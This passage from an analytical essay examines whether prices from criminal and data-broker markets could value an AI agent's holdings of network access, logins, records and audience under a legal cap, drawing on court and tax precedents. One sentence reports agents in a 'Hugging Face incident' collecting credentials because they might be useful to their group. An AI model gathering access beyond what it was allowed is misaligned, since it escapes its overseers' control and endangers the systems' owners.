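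Kravitz also rejected the idea behind the calculation, arguing that Twitter owned the account and that nobody could own the followers, who were people free to leave whenever they liked. He said any value came from his posts and from people's interest in him. If a court had to value the account, he argued, it should also consider the number and content of the tweets, who wrote them and who was doing the valuing. PhoneDog replied that Twitter's ban on selling accounts made no difference, because the followers were like a customer list and brought visitors to its website, where it earned money from advertising.

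In November 2011, the court said it couldn't yet decide whether PhoneDog owned anything in the account or how to value it. It let the case continue because it couldn't be certain that the claim was worth less than $75,000. It dismissed PhoneDog's claims that Kravitz had interfered with its business relationships, but allowed the company to rewrite them. In January 2012, it let the rewritten claims proceed. According to Business Insurance's *Lawsuit over allegedly stolen Twitter followers can proceed*, the judge accepted that losing the followers could reduce traffic to the website and so harm PhoneDog's advertising sales.

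By March 2012, the claim had reached $765,000, according to IP Intelligence Report's *A Penny for Your Tweet?* (2012). That is exactly 18 months at PhoneDog's original rate. The calculation still used 17,000 followers, but the total had more than doubled because it covered more months.

A cap would need the value of the account on a single day, so a regulator who accepted the $2.50 would have to turn a monthly rate into a lump sum. One way is to add up future months until the followers have gone. If there are *N* followers, each is worth *m* a month and a share *d* of them leaves every month, then, ignoring interest and new followers, the total is

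$$V = Nm + Nm(1-d) + Nm(1-d)^2 + \dots = \frac{Nm}{d}$$

Using PhoneDog's numbers, the account is worth $850,000 if 5% of followers leave each month and $4.25 million if 1% leave. Neither side had measured the actual rate.

The case settled in December 2012, so the court never ruled on the $2.50 figure. The parties didn't disclose the terms, but Kravitz kept the account, which by then had more than 23,000 followers, according to Insurance Journal (2012). As Snyder (2012) observed, the settlement left open how much a follower is worth.

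### One account, several prices

Suppose an agent runs a YouTube channel with 100,000 subscribers. The table values the channel by sale price, by advertising and by the cost of buying subscribers. The advertising rows assume that every subscriber sees every video and use the average of 63 euro cents per 1,000 views. These rows are in euros because the exchange rate matters little compared with the gaps between the methods.

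| Method | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising, to reach everyone once | 100 × €0.63 | €63 |
| Buying 100,000 subscribers | 100 × $16.52 | $1,652 |
| Sale, from the medians on 11 marketplaces | 100 × $29.53 | $2,953 |
| Advertising, to reach everyone weekly for a year | 52 × €63 | €3,276 |
| Sale, from the average on one marketplace | 100 × $194.90 | $19,490 |
| PhoneDog's rate, for one month | 100,000 × $2.50 | $250,000 |

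The two sale prices differ by a factor of more than six, although both come from advertisements for YouTube channels. The higher one is the $160.4 million that sellers wanted for 4,641 channels divided by the channels' 823 million subscribers, so large and expensive channels affect it most. The lower one comes from the middle of the market. Neither figure clearly applies to a channel with 100,000 subscribers, which is larger than most channels on sale.

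The advertising price depends on how often the agent posts and how many subscribers watch. With daily videos, the same channel would be worth about €23,000 a year. If only one subscriber in ten watched each video, that would fall to €2,300. An inspector could check how often a channel has posted, but anyone setting a limit on what the agent may hold would have to assume how often it will post.

Bought subscribers are cheap because they are fake. Giving a new channel the same displayed subscriber count would cost $1,652, but the channel would still have no real audience. If the law valued subscribers at the average asking price, the deployer would add $19,490 to its agent's measured holdings without enabling the agent to reach more people.

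## How far does one agent's total move with the choice of price?

In this invented example, an AI agent runs sales for a retailer and has to stay under a cap of $50,000. It holds passwords to three suppliers' networks, 200 account logins, a file of 500,000 customer records, and a few YouTube channels with 100,000 subscribers in all. The prices are real and come from the markets for access, logins, data and audience reach.

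The table shows the value of each holding at a low, a middle and a high price. A regulator could defend all twelve prices by citing a published source. The table leaves out weaker figures, such as PhoneDog's monthly rate per follower and the prices of stolen records.

| Holding | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 network accesses | $1,317 ($439 each) | $8,178 ($2,726 each) | $339,825 ($113,275 each) |
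| 200 account logins | $21 ($0.10 each) | $1,400 ($7 each) | $2,714 ($13.57 each) |
| 500,000 records | $5,000 ($0.01 each) | $10,000 ($0.02 each) | $160,000 ($0.32 each) |
| 100,000 subscribers | $1,652 ($16.52 per 1,000) | $2,953 ($29.53 per 1,000) | $19,490 ($194.90 per 1,000) |
| Total | $7,990 | $22,531 | $522,029 |

The agent's total is less than a sixth of the legal limit at the low prices, less than half at the middle prices, and more than ten times the limit at the high prices. The high total is 65 times the low one, even though the passwords, files and channels are the same.

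The low price for a login is the $5 median price of a Genesis log divided by the 48 logins in an average log. The middle price is the median for accounts sold one at a time, and the high price is the mean in Madarie and colleagues' sample. Logins could also be priced by the stolen profile. The average profile that Campobasso and Allodi recorded held about 20 credentials, so 200 logins would make ten profiles, together worth $213 at the average asking price. But one profile in their data held 883 credentials, so all 200 logins could come from a single profile.

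For records, the low price is one cent each, which *Data Brokers Are Selling Service Member Information for Pennies* (2023) quotes from the Duke study for "much larger purchases". The broker whose price list the team obtained was asking two cents per record for 500,000 records. The high price is the most that Sherman and colleagues paid for a record.

The low price for subscribers is what fake ones cost, and the high price is the average that sellers asked on one marketplace. The middle price comes from the medians that Beluri and colleagues collected, and known sales partly support it. About four channels of the median size on offer would have 100,000 subscribers in total. Four accounts at the average sale price in *Chameleon Channels*, $731, would cost $2,924, although those sales include accounts on other platforms.

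### The access line in full

The network accesses have the widest range of prices, and the average of about $6,400 on the forum RAMP adds a fourth figure. The next table uses all four and keeps the other three holdings at their middle prices, which total $14,353.

| Price of one access | Three accesses | Agent's total | Under the $50,000 cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $439 | $1,317 | $15,670 | Yes |
| $2,726 | $8,178 | $22,531 | Yes |
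| $6,400 | $19,200 | $33,553 | Yes |
| $113,275 | $339,825 | $354,178 | No |

The highest value for the three accesses is 258 times the lowest. The agent reaches the cap when one access costs

$$\frac{50{,}000 - 14{,}353}{3} \approx \$11{,}882$$

Only the last price in the table is above that, and it is the average that one forum, DarkForums, distorted. A careful regulator would probably reject it, but one in a hurry might not notice the distortion, because Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) repeats the $113,275 "per listing" in a passage that doesn't mention it.

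The total also depends on how accesses are counted. This agent's three passwords open three separate networks, but another agent might have three ways into one network. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 71.4% of brokers in Rapid7's 2024 data offered a variety of options with each sale, such as a choice of entry points into the same organisation. A regulator who counted listings as brokers do might treat those three ways in as one access, which would reduce the value at the middle price from $8,178 to $2,726.

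### Which price decides the verdict

Analysts who value a company often change one assumption at a time to see which matters most, which is a simple form of sensitivity analysis. The table below applies this method to the agent, and its last column gives the price at which the total would reach $50,000.

| Holding | Total at its low price | Total at its high price | Price that reaches the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
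| Network accesses | $15,670 | $354,178 | $11,882 each |
| Account logins | $21,152 | $23,845 | $144 each |
| Records | $17,531 | $172,531 | 7.5 cents each |
| Subscribers | $21,230 | $39,068 | $304 per 1,000 |

Two of the four prices can each put the agent's total over the cap on their own. The price of a login hardly affects the total, even though its high value is about 130 times its low value, because 200 logins cost little at any price in the range.

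The result for records is more worrying than the one for access because it doesn't depend on a distorted average. Every price the Duke team paid was 12 cents or more, well above the 7.5 cents that would put the agent in breach. But the price list offers a file of exactly this length at two cents, which keeps the agent within the cap. A regulator could reasonably rely on completed sales and find a breach, or rely on an offer for the right quantity and find none.

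Even if RAMP's $6,400 replaced the $113,275 average as the high price for access, the high total would still be $201,404, four times the cap.

With three prices for each of four holdings, there are 81 ways to value the agent. It breaches the cap in 45 of them and complies in 36. Neither result depends on one unusual combination of prices, but the counts aren't probabilities, because some prices are more reliable than others.

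The choice of price also changes which part of the total is largest. Records are the largest part at the low prices (63%) and the middle prices (44%). At the high prices, network access is the largest at 65%, and records make up 31%. To get back under the cap, a deployer would delete customer records under one price list and give up a supplier's password under another.

### Two agents that change places

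A regulator with limited staff might inspect the agents with the highest totals first. For example, a maintenance agent might hold only five network accesses, and a mailing agent might hold only a file of 500,000 records.

| Prices | Maintenance agent | Mailing agent | Larger total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $2,195 | $5,000 | Mailing |
| Middle | $13,630 | $10,000 | Maintenance |
| High | $566,375 | $160,000 | Maintenance |

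The order reverses between the low and middle prices, so again the distorted average isn't to blame. If every price doubled, both totals would double and the order would stay the same. The order depends only on how many records cost as much as one access. The maintenance agent comes first when

$$5 \times p_{\text{access}} > 500{,}000 \times p_{\text{record}}$$

which means that one access has to be worth more than 100,000 records. At the low prices it is worth 43,900, and at the middle prices 136,300. Combining the lowest price for access with the highest for records gives about 1,400, and the opposite combination gives over 11 million.

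A single currency was attractive partly because it would show how many records are as worrying as one login. For network access, that number varies by a factor of more than 8,000 depending on which published price is used.

The choice of prices could also decide which of the two deployers faces a penalty. With access at $113,275 and records at two cents, only the maintenance agent exceeds the $50,000 cap. With access at $2,726 and records at 32 cents, only the mailing agent does.

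### How much depends on the invented quantities

The verdicts depend heavily on the invented numbers. With any cap between $7,990 and $522,029, the sales agent would pass at the low prices and fail at the high ones, but it would pass at both with a cap of $1 million. The example can't show how many real agents would be close enough to a real cap for the choice of price to matter.

The spread between the totals depends less on the inventory. Let *r* be the high price of each kind of holding divided by its low price, and let *s* be that kind's share of the total at the low prices. Then

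$$\frac{V_{\text{high}}}{V_{\text{low}}} = \sum_{i} s_i \, r_i$$

The shares add up to one, so the ratio of the high total to the low total is a weighted average of the four price ratios. Those are about 258 for network access, 130 for logins, 32 for records and 12 for subscribers. An average must lie within the range of its inputs, so an agent's high total is between about 12 and 258 times its low total, whatever mix of these four holdings it has.

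This assumes that the same unit prices apply to every quantity, but brokers give bulk discounts. It also takes the twelve prices as given. If RAMP's average were the high price for access, the sales agent's high total would be 25 times its low total instead of 65 times. That range is still too wide for a deployer to know whether the agent complies.

### The same source at different dates

The factor of 65 measures how much published prices differ. It doesn't show how much the agent's total would change from one year to the next, because the low and high prices mostly come from different sources. Measuring that change requires prices from the same source on different dates.

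Darkweb IQ's average price for network access fell between the start of 2023 and the start of 2026. At average prices, the sales agent's three accesses would have been worth $4,281 at the start of 2023, $2,013 in 2025 and $1,317 at the start of 2026. The 2025 value uses the $671 average that Chapman cites, which is probably from the same series. With the agent's other holdings at their middle prices, its total would have fallen from $18,634 to $15,670 over the three years, and it would have complied throughout.

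A regulator who switched from one company's 2023 average to another's could have changed the value of the accesses about as much as three years of falling prices did. The 2023 averages from Darkweb IQ, Cyberint and Flare differ by a factor of up to 3.3, while Darkweb IQ's average fell by a factor of 3.25 in three years.

The same method splits up the factor of 258 between the highest and lowest prices for access:

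$$\frac{113{,}275}{439} = \frac{113{,}275}{671} \times \frac{671}{439} \approx 169 \times 1.5$$

The first factor compares two sources for 2025, and the second compares 2025 with early 2026 in what is probably one series. Nearly all of the gap therefore comes from disagreement between sources. The split is approximate because the $671 figure covers all of 2025, while the $113,275 figure covers only the second half.

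We can't make the same comparison with Rapid7's fortyfold rise, because the company added two forums between its counts. Using only the original three wouldn't have solved the problem, because their average would have gone from covering mostly XSS listings to mostly Exploit ones. Rapid7 found almost 200 access threads on XSS in 2024, more than on any other forum it followed, and only 18 in the second half of 2025.

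Prices on a single forum can still move enough to change whether the agent's total exceeds the cap. They rose sixfold on Exploit and halved on Breached. Rapid7 doesn't give either forum's starting price, so this calculation assumes both began at the overall 2024 average of $2,726. Exploit's rise would have taken the three accesses from $8,178 to $49,068 and the agent's total from $22,531 to $63,421, which is over the cap. Breached's fall would have reduced the total to $18,442. Both samples are small, so a few unusual listings could account for much of either change.

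The agent's other holdings have no comparable price series. The NATO centre's experiments come closest for audience reach, but the mix of fake engagement that the researchers bought changed between experiments. Personal records are the largest part of the agent's total at both the low and middle prices, but the Duke team's purchases give prices only for 2023.

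## Do these prices track what a cap is meant to limit?

Market prices for access, data and audience reach differ widely. But even a reliable price, based on thousands of honest sales, might be the wrong one to use in a cap. Market prices depend on what buyers expect to earn, while a legislator who caps an agent's holdings wants to limit what the agent could do with them.

Consider a criminal deciding how much to pay for a stolen login. If *s* is the chance of making money from it, *g* is the takings if that works, and *c* is the cost of trying, including the risk of arrest, the most the login is worth is

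$$b = sg - c$$

In an invented example, if a login gives a buyer a 10% chance of taking $50,000 and using it costs $4,000, the login is worth $1,000. If better policing raises the cost to $4,600, the login is worth only $400, even though it opens the same system. These values are also the most a buyer would pay. When many sellers have similar logins, they undercut one another, and the price can fall far below that.

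The formula doesn't measure the damage to other people. In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, Herley and Florêncio (2009) mention a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned the spammer $2,731. If one in a hundred of those emails had taken up one second of someone's time, people would have lost about 970 hours. At $3 an hour or more, that time is worth more than the spammer earned.

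### Dangerous access with few buyers

Someone with a login to a small town's flood-warning system could silence a real warning or send thousands of people out of their homes with a false one. Yet it might well sell for less than a login to an online shop, because a thief would struggle to make money from it. The system would store no card numbers, and the town would have little money to pay a ransom.

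Buyers seem to favour what they can turn into money. In the Russian market that Campobasso and Allodi studied, buyers disproportionately chose profiles that came with cryptocurrency accounts. In *Markets for Cybercrime Tools and Stolen Information* (2014), a RAND study based partly on expert interviews, Ablon, Libicki and Golay report that a product's expected yield influences its price. They add that thieves who come across trade secrets by accident may struggle to find a buyer, even though the right buyer might pay a great deal.

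Some of the most sensitive material may have no visible price. Marjanov and Hutchings found no evidence in 15 years of research that data stolen through industrial espionage or state hacking appears on these markets. They suspect that it moves through a more closed economy.

Ransomware is the best argument that price tracks danger. Ransomware gangs make money from disruption, so access that could shut down a hospital or a factory attracts buyers because it is dangerous. Brokers ask their highest prices for access to large enterprises and critical sectors, as one would expect if price rose with danger.

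This reply works for victims who can pay, but not for the flood-warning system or for an agent that isn't trying to make money. Some of the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident reportedly collected credentials because the credentials might be useful to the group, and a resale price is a poor measure of that kind of usefulness.

### Two credentials that work together

Many companies require one employee to enter a large payment and another to approve it. In an invented example, a thief with just one of these employees' logins could see a few invoices, and each login sells for $20 on its own. With both logins, the thief could send $50,000 out of the company, and a buyer would pay $5,000 for the pair.

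| What the agent holds | Single prices added up | Price of the set |
|---|---|---|
| Login that enters payments | $20 | $20 |
| Login that approves payments | $20 | $20 |
| Both | $40 | $5,000 |
| Both, and a second login that approves payments | $60 | $5,000 |

A cap that adds up the prices of individual logins would record $40 for an agent that can empty the account. The second login adds $20 to the agent's measured holdings and makes it able to empty the account. The third adds another $20 but only provides a spare in case one of the others stops working.

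Adding up separate prices can also give too high a total. *Malware Finances and Operations* reports infected devices priced at about $5 each, although their 48 logins came to $336 when priced one at a time. No standard correction would fix both this case and the earlier one, where the sum is too low.

A regulator could reply by pricing whole sets. With *n* credentials there are

$$2^n - n - 1$$

possible sets of two or more. Ten credentials make 1,013 sets, and 20 make more than a million. The retailer's sales agent in the earlier example held 200 logins, which make 19,900 pairs before anyone considers larger groups. No market quotes prices for most of these.

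It would be more practical to ban the few combinations that matter, as Zhu and Wang's limits do. But lawmakers can forbid an agent to hold both payment logins without knowing that the pair sells for $5,000.

### One login, many copies

A thief can sell a login and still have it. Herley and Florêncio give the example of a stolen login to an account holding $2,000. A buyer who is the only one trying might take the full balance. If the thief has sold it to ten people and each is equally likely to get there first, each can expect only $200. A buyer can't easily shut the others out by changing the password, because most financial companies would email the owner about the change.

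A stolen login sells for less when buyers expect more copies to be in circulation, though every copy opens the account. Other people's copies may make no difference to an agent that only wants to read somebody's email. The price can even be zero for a login that may still work. *Malware Finances and Operations* suggests that some criminals publish stolen logins after exploiting them, to hide their own activity among that of many new intruders.

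Prices for lawful data have the same problem. A broker who sells a record for 20 cents can sell it again the next day, so the price doesn't measure what it would be worth to be the record's only holder.

Some sellers offer something closer to sole control. The market that Campobasso and Allodi studied sold each profile only once, but a buyer still couldn't rule out that there were free copies elsewhere, as there were for some victims on Genesis Market.

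The price of a copy is arguably the right price for a cap when the agent has the money to buy another copy and permission to spend it. If such an agent could buy a deleted file again for $10,000, making it delete the file achieves little, so a low price is correct. For an agent with neither the money nor the permission, the file is much harder to replace than the low price implies.

Copies also inflate the count. An agent that keeps five copies of a customer file holds five times as many records as it would with one, but no more information. The cap could easily correct for this by counting each distinct record once.

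### Access that the deployer granted

A hospital might give an agent an administrator login to maintain the hospital's computers. The agent paid nothing for the login and has no right to sell it, so the only available prices are those that criminals charge for similar stolen logins.

If the hospital's agent malfunctions, the login it was granted can do as much damage as a stolen one, so it seems reasonable to value the two similarly. But criminals pay less for a stolen login because it may expire, be discovered or turn out to be fraudulent. Those discounts don't apply to the agent's login, so the criminal price is probably too low for it.

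On the other hand, the hospital can cancel the login within minutes if it sees something wrong, so the login is less dangerous than it would be if an undetected thief had it. A resale price doesn't account for this difference. The two errors are in opposite directions, and no research has been found that measures either.

A total in money also doesn't show how an agent got each holding. Under a $5,000 cap, an agent with $3,000 of stolen access would comply, just like an agent with $3,000 of granted access. The law could exempt whatever the deployer grants, but that would also exempt the hospital's administrator login, which may be the most powerful thing the agent ever holds.

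### A cap that loosens as access gets cheaper

If one network access costs *p* and the cap is *C*, an agent that holds nothing else can hold *C/p* such accesses, rounded down. At Darkweb IQ's average price of $1,427 for early 2023, a $10,000 cap allows seven. At its 2026 average of $439, the same cap allows 22, so the agent can hold about three times as many ways into other people's networks without any change in the law.

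If AI tools are part of the reason prices fell, as Darkweb IQ believes, the limit also loosens just as access becomes easier to obtain.

A single large theft can have the same effect within weeks or months. One expert told Ablon and colleagues that the price of a stolen record fell from $15 to $20 down to $0.75 over a relatively short period, after a breach flooded the market. A $10,000 cap would have allowed 500 to 666 records at the old prices and 13,333 at the new one.

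Prices may also have fallen because more of the access on sale is hard to use, which would justify some of the loosening. If 22 poor accesses can do no more damage than seven good ones, the cap should allow more of them. But a regulator would apply the market average to whatever access an agent holds, and the logins a deployer gives its agent don't get worse because criminals elsewhere are selling more bad ones.

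The regulator could lower the cap whenever prices fell. To keep the limit at seven accesses, the cap would have to drop from $10,000 to $3,073. For an agent that holds only network access, a cap adjusted this way is just a limit of seven accesses, so converting them into money adds nothing.

### Sellers who cheat

Criminal markets are also far from perfect. Herley and Florêncio, who worked at Microsoft Research, asked why thieves were offering stolen card numbers for between 50 cents and $12 when the cards had thousands of dollars available. Their paper's title is "Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver." Either the card numbers were worth less than they seemed, or something was wrong with the market.

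Part of their answer is that many sellers were frauds, known as "rippers", who took the money and delivered nothing. In one study they cite, 22% of the card numbers posted on a chat channel failed a simple arithmetic check that genuine numbers pass. Buyers couldn't tell honest sellers from rippers in advance. They also had no way to get their money back, and a seller with a bad reputation could return under a new name.

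Economists call this a market for lemons, after the slang for a bad used car. In the standard model, sellers know what their goods are worth and buyers know only the average. Suppose the values sellers place on their logins are spread evenly from zero up, and buyers value each login at one and a half times what it is worth to its seller. At a price of $100, only logins worth less than $100 to their sellers are for sale, and these are worth $50 to them on average, so buyers will pay at most $75. At $75, sellers with more valuable logins leave, the average drops to $37.50 and buyers will pay only $56.25. The price keeps falling until there is no trade, even though every login is worth more to buyers than to its seller.

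Where trade survives, the cheats act as a tax on it. Herley and Florêncio start from a survey that put the typical fraud on a stolen card at $350 and assume that banks stop 90% of it, which leaves $35. The card sells for $3.50, and the buyer wants to double the money at risk. If *f* is the share of cards that come from cheats, then

$$35(1-f) - 3.50 = 3.50$$

which gives *f* = 0.8. Of every 1,000 cards sold, 800 would be worthless. Buyers would spend $3,500, of which the cheats would get $2,800 and the honest sellers $700.

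The 80% is an illustrative figure, not a measurement. If banks stopped 98% of the fraud, a card would be worth $7, and the same calculation would imply no cheats. A price of $3.50 could therefore come from a market full of cheats or from an honest market in cards that rarely work. Herley and Florêncio accept that both causes are present, and say that goods on these markets are easy to acquire but hard to turn into money. They also point out that none of the studies they reviewed had observed a completed sale.

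Cheating can lower what honest sellers receive while also raising published average prices. Someone with nothing to sell can advertise at any price, and the most exaggerated prices move the average most.

Their evidence comes from open chat channels, and later markets had ways to build trust. Marjanov and Hutchings describe forums that track sellers' reputations, settle disputes and require an existing member to vouch for a newcomer. Many offer escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the buyer receives the goods. But trade is now moving to messaging apps such as Telegram, which have fewer of these safeguards, and Marjanov and Hutchings think the old distrust may return.

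One expert whom Ablon and colleagues interviewed estimated that 30% of sellers on lower-tier markets cheat, but said that buyers in the higher tiers are rarely cheated. Another expert thought there were very few cheats. Ablon and colleagues also give an estimate that cheated buyers recover their money in only 15% to 20% of cases.

A 30% rate of cheating would have a small effect on price compared with the spread in published averages for network access, which differ by a factor of 258. In Herley and Florêncio's example, a card would sell for $17.50 if no one cheated and for $12.25, or 30% less, if 30% of cards came from cheats. This simple calculation leaves out good sellers who avoid the market altogether, so the true effect could be larger.

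Vetting also appears to affect the price of exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. *Cream Skimming the Underground* (2023) reports a median price of $100 on a group of hacking forums and $2,000 on a Russian market whose administrators approve each member. The paper attributes the higher prices to the vetting. It also notes that users of the cheaper forums tended to offer repackaged versions of old exploits, so the goods weren't the same.

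In *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, Allodi (2017) found underground exploit prices of $150 to $8,000, as high as or higher than those on comparable legal markets. The Russian market in the other paper has the same $8,000 maximum, so both papers may describe the same market. Still, fraud doesn't push down every criminal price. A regulator who used prices from several forums would be combining different discounts for distrust, all unrelated to an agent's capabilities.

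### Broker receipts and ransoms

If fraud and hard-to-use goods explain low prices, the buyers of network access shouldn't earn much more than they pay. Cryptocurrency payments allow a rough check. The Record reports that Chainalysis traced about $820 million to ransomware gangs in 2025, compared with the $14 million it traced to brokers, so brokers received less than two cents for every dollar of ransom.

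The 59-to-1 ratio of ransoms to broker sales doesn't show how much access is worth relative to its price. Gangs also break in by themselves, so some of the $820 million in ransoms never depended on a broker. Brokers also sell to customers who aren't ransomware gangs, and a broker who takes a share of the ransom may not appear in the $14 million in sales. A gang may also use access this year that it bought last year. Gangs have to pay for software, labour and laundering out of the ransoms. Only 28% of victims paid in 2025, so the ransoms also have to cover the cost of failed attacks.

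The ransom total, like the brokers' total, will probably grow. Chainalysis raised its 2024 ransom figure from $813 million to $892 million as it discovered more payments. It had earlier raised its 2022 figure by 24%, according to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*.

The ransom total seems more reliable than the figure for brokers' income because a second count, made with a different method, supports it. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial crime unit, added up the payments that banks and other financial companies reported to it and also arrived at about $1.1 billion for 2023. The agreement may be partly luck, since FinCEN relies on reports filed in the United States and Chainalysis traces payments worldwide. We found no comparable second count of brokers' income.

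The median ransom rose from $12,738 in 2024 to $59,565 in 2025 while the average price of access fell, and this divergence is perhaps more informative than the ratio. Total ransoms stayed roughly level. An oversupply of access would explain why its price fell even though the typical successful attack brought in more. With such an oversupply, the price can be a poor guide even to what the buyer earns.

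Ransoms, in turn, are a poor guide to the damage an attack causes. The casino company MGM Resorts paid no ransom after an attack in 2023 but put its losses at over $100 million. The 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover caused more than $2.5 billion in economic damage, about three times all the ransoms that Chainalysis traced that year. A cap based on the price of access would be even further removed from such losses than one based on ransoms.

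### What prices get right

Market prices rank some holdings sensibly. Typical prices are $7 for a stolen account and hundreds or thousands of dollars for access to a company's network, and few people would dispute that the network is the greater worry. Administrator access costs more than an ordinary staff login. Ablon and colleagues report that stolen cards with higher credit limits also cost more. Buyers risk their own money on these judgements, so they have a reason to be careful that an official drawing up a table of points wouldn't have.

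A rough measure can also be good enough for extreme cases. If an agent's holdings exceed the cap even at the lowest published prices, the regulator doesn't have to decide which source is right. Such an agent probably deserves a closer look, even if nobody can say exactly how dangerous it is.

How much error is tolerable depends on its consequences. If a regulator uses prices to choose which agents to inspect first, a mistake wastes some of an inspector's time. But if the regulator uses them to decide whether a deployer has broken the law, a mistake can penalize a hospital whose agent has only maintained its computers.

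A legal limit would also change what agents hold, because deployers close to the cap would look for access that lets an agent do the most for the lowest official price, such as the pair of payment logins that count for $40. Even if prices ranked 90 out of 100 kinds of access correctly, the agents nearest the limit would hold a disproportionate share of the other ten.

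## How have courts and tax authorities valued things that cannot lawfully be sold?

Courts and tax authorities have valued stolen securities, heroin and looted art, although their holders had no right to sell them. They usually look for a price in whatever market the goods had, even a criminal one. US sentencing guidelines also set a fixed amount for stolen credentials, which requires no market evidence.

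### What thieves pay one another

U.S. federal law makes it a crime to move goods worth $5,000 or more across state lines knowing they were stolen. Section 2311 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, in a copy checked in February 2026, defines value as "face, par, or market value, whichever is the greatest". Face value is the amount written on a document, and par is the nominal value of a share or bond. The U.S. Department of Justice's *National Stolen Property Act*, an archived page from its manual for prosecutors, adds that the values of all goods in a single indictment are added together. A cap on an agent's holdings would total values in much the same way.

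Blank documents are hard to value. A blank money order, for example, costs almost nothing to print, but a thief can fill it in and cash it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evidence Of Theft From Interstate Shipment*, the solution is often to use the "thieves' market", the price that criminals would pay one another.

The leading cases come from related statutes with similar definitions of value. In *United States v. Ditata* (1972), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to value stock certificates stolen from an interstate shipment. They might have been worth very little when stolen, but criminals would later have paid a substantial price for them. The court thought Congress could not have meant to give a light penalty to someone on the way to sell such goods, so it valued the certificates as of the time Ditata unlawfully possessed them.

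The Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Gale Hearold Johnson* (1971) concerned 64 blank postal money orders from a burglary. The charge required them to be worth more than $100 in total. Johnson objected to the evidence about a thieves' market and to the judge's jury instructions on it, but the appeals court upheld his conviction. The evidence didn't need to be precise, because any price above $1.56 per money order would have been enough.

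A defendant can't use a low price on an illegal market to reduce the value of what he sold. Erroll Robinson sold food stamps with a face value of $170 to an undercover agent for $70, and argued that the lower figure made his crime a misdemeanour. In *United States of America v. Erroll Bernard Robinson* (1982), the Eighth Circuit rejected this argument and upheld his felony conviction.

In *United States v. Onyiego* (2002), the Fifth Circuit accepted prices that criminals had made up. Members of a conspiracy had filled in stolen blank airline tickets and sold them. One defendant objected that the prosecution had used the invented prices as the tickets' face value, but the court saw no requirement that a face value be true. In *United States v. Edward Sarkisian*, a case about a cheque, the Ninth Circuit likewise held that "intrinsic value" is not a standard in section 2311.

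A cap could borrow the rule that the greatest value applies, which would settle which of several published prices to use. But this would value the retailer's sales agent from the earlier example at $522,029, against a cap of $50,000. Most of that total comes from an average price for network access that listings on DarkForums distorted. Using the highest figure prevents a thief from benefiting from a low one, but under a cap, whether a deployer had broken the law would depend on the most exaggerated advertisements.

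### Why heroin was worth £71,424 and also nothing

In 2006, the English Court of Appeal held that a drug importer had gained nothing from his drugs, because something that nobody can lawfully buy or sell has no market value. *Hussain, Regina v* summarises that decision, which lasted three years.

The case that ended it, *R v Islam*, involved heroin from Bangladesh. Customs officers seized two consignments at the port before they reached Islam, and one contained 0.438 kg of heroin. According to the Court of Appeal judgment, a judge ordered Islam to pay £404,604 in 2007. The judge had counted the heroin's wholesale value, £71,424, as part of Islam's gain from his crimes. The Court of Appeal followed its 2006 decision and reduced the order.

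In 2009, the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, reversed that decision by three votes to two. According to WLR Daily's (2009) summary, a court may value goods that have only an illegal market at the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller there. The majority found this consistent with the wording and spirit of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, while Lords Walker and Neuberger dissented, according to the Law Gazette's *Confiscation orders*. ICLR's *R v Islam* (2009) notes that the 2025 edition of *Blackstone's Criminal Practice*, a standard handbook for criminal lawyers, still includes the decision under the valuation of benefit.

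The heroin still had no value for another part of the same calculation. A court first works out the offender's benefit, *B*, which is the value of what he obtained through crime. It then works out the available amount, *A*, which is what he has left to pay with. In general, he has to pay the smaller of the two:

$$\text{order} = \min(B, A)$$

Heroin counts towards *B* because an importer who obtains it has something other criminals would pay for, but it doesn't count towards *A* because he can't use seized drugs to pay a court. *At what price?* (2009), a commentary on the case, points out that police may arrest someone before he sells his drugs, as happened to Islam. If the drugs had no value at that stage, his benefit would depend on how quickly the police caught him.

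The benefit and the amount to be recovered can differ widely. In a drugs case that later reached the Court of Appeal as *Kakkad, R v* (2015), the trial judge put the benefit at £2,286,472.80 and the amount to be recovered at £324,184.53, about 14% of the benefit.

A cap would similarly need to specify its purpose and the date of valuation. If it applies to what an agent can do today, a login that its owner has cancelled should count for nothing, like the seized heroin. But if the law penalises what an agent gathered earlier, the login should count at its value when it still worked.

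Courts and tax authorities that accepted black-market prices still had to choose which one to use. The judge in *Islam* used the wholesale price, but the US tax authority used the retail price for a smuggler who died before he could sell anything. Five years after *Islam*, the Court of Appeal dealt with another dispute over how to value drugs as benefit in *Elsayed v The Crown* (2014).

### A plane full of marijuana

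In January 1987, a smuggler planned to land a plane full of marijuana at night on an unused stretch of motorway in Florida. A storm delayed the accomplices who were supposed to light the landing strip, and the plane crashed, killing him. Police confiscated about 660 pounds of marijuana from the crash site and the accomplices' truck.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, then had to decide whether his estate owed tax on the drugs. *The Pink Panther Meets the Grim Reaper* (Turnier, 1993) discusses the decision, Technical Advice Memorandum 9207004. The IRS counted the marijuana as part of the estate and valued it at the retail street price in the part of the city where the smuggler had intended to sell it. It assumed the marijuana was of average quality, because the authorities had destroyed it and nobody could test it. The IRS also refused any deduction for the confiscation,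 on the ground that a deduction would undermine the policy against drug trafficking.

The IRS chose the retail price because the intended buyers included street dealers as well as their suppliers. Turnier notes that the IRS didn't consider whether anyone could sell so much at retail in a day, or how selling that much would affect the street price. The same problem arises with customer records. One data broker asked 20 cents per record for a small order and two cents per record for a large one. Turnier would use the market where the holder would have sold, even if prices were higher in another market.

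Such a memorandum applies only to the taxpayer whose case prompted it, but it shows that a tax authority can value contraband from very little evidence if it is willing to make assumptions.

An earlier memorandum dealt with the Quedlinburg treasures, which an American soldier, Joseph Meador, stole from a German church during the Second World War and posted home to Texas. Although Meador never legally owned them, the IRS included them in his estate because he had been able to use them, profit from them and pass them on. A cap would need a similar principle, since an agent owns nothing.

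Estimates of the treasures' value on the legitimate art market ranged from $50 million to $100 million. One manuscript was worth $9 million on that market, but the manuscript and several lesser items together would have fetched only $3 million on the illicit market. The heirs eventually returned everything to Germany for a "finder's fee" of $2.75 million. The IRS held that the estate should include the treasures at the highest price a willing buyer would have paid in either market.

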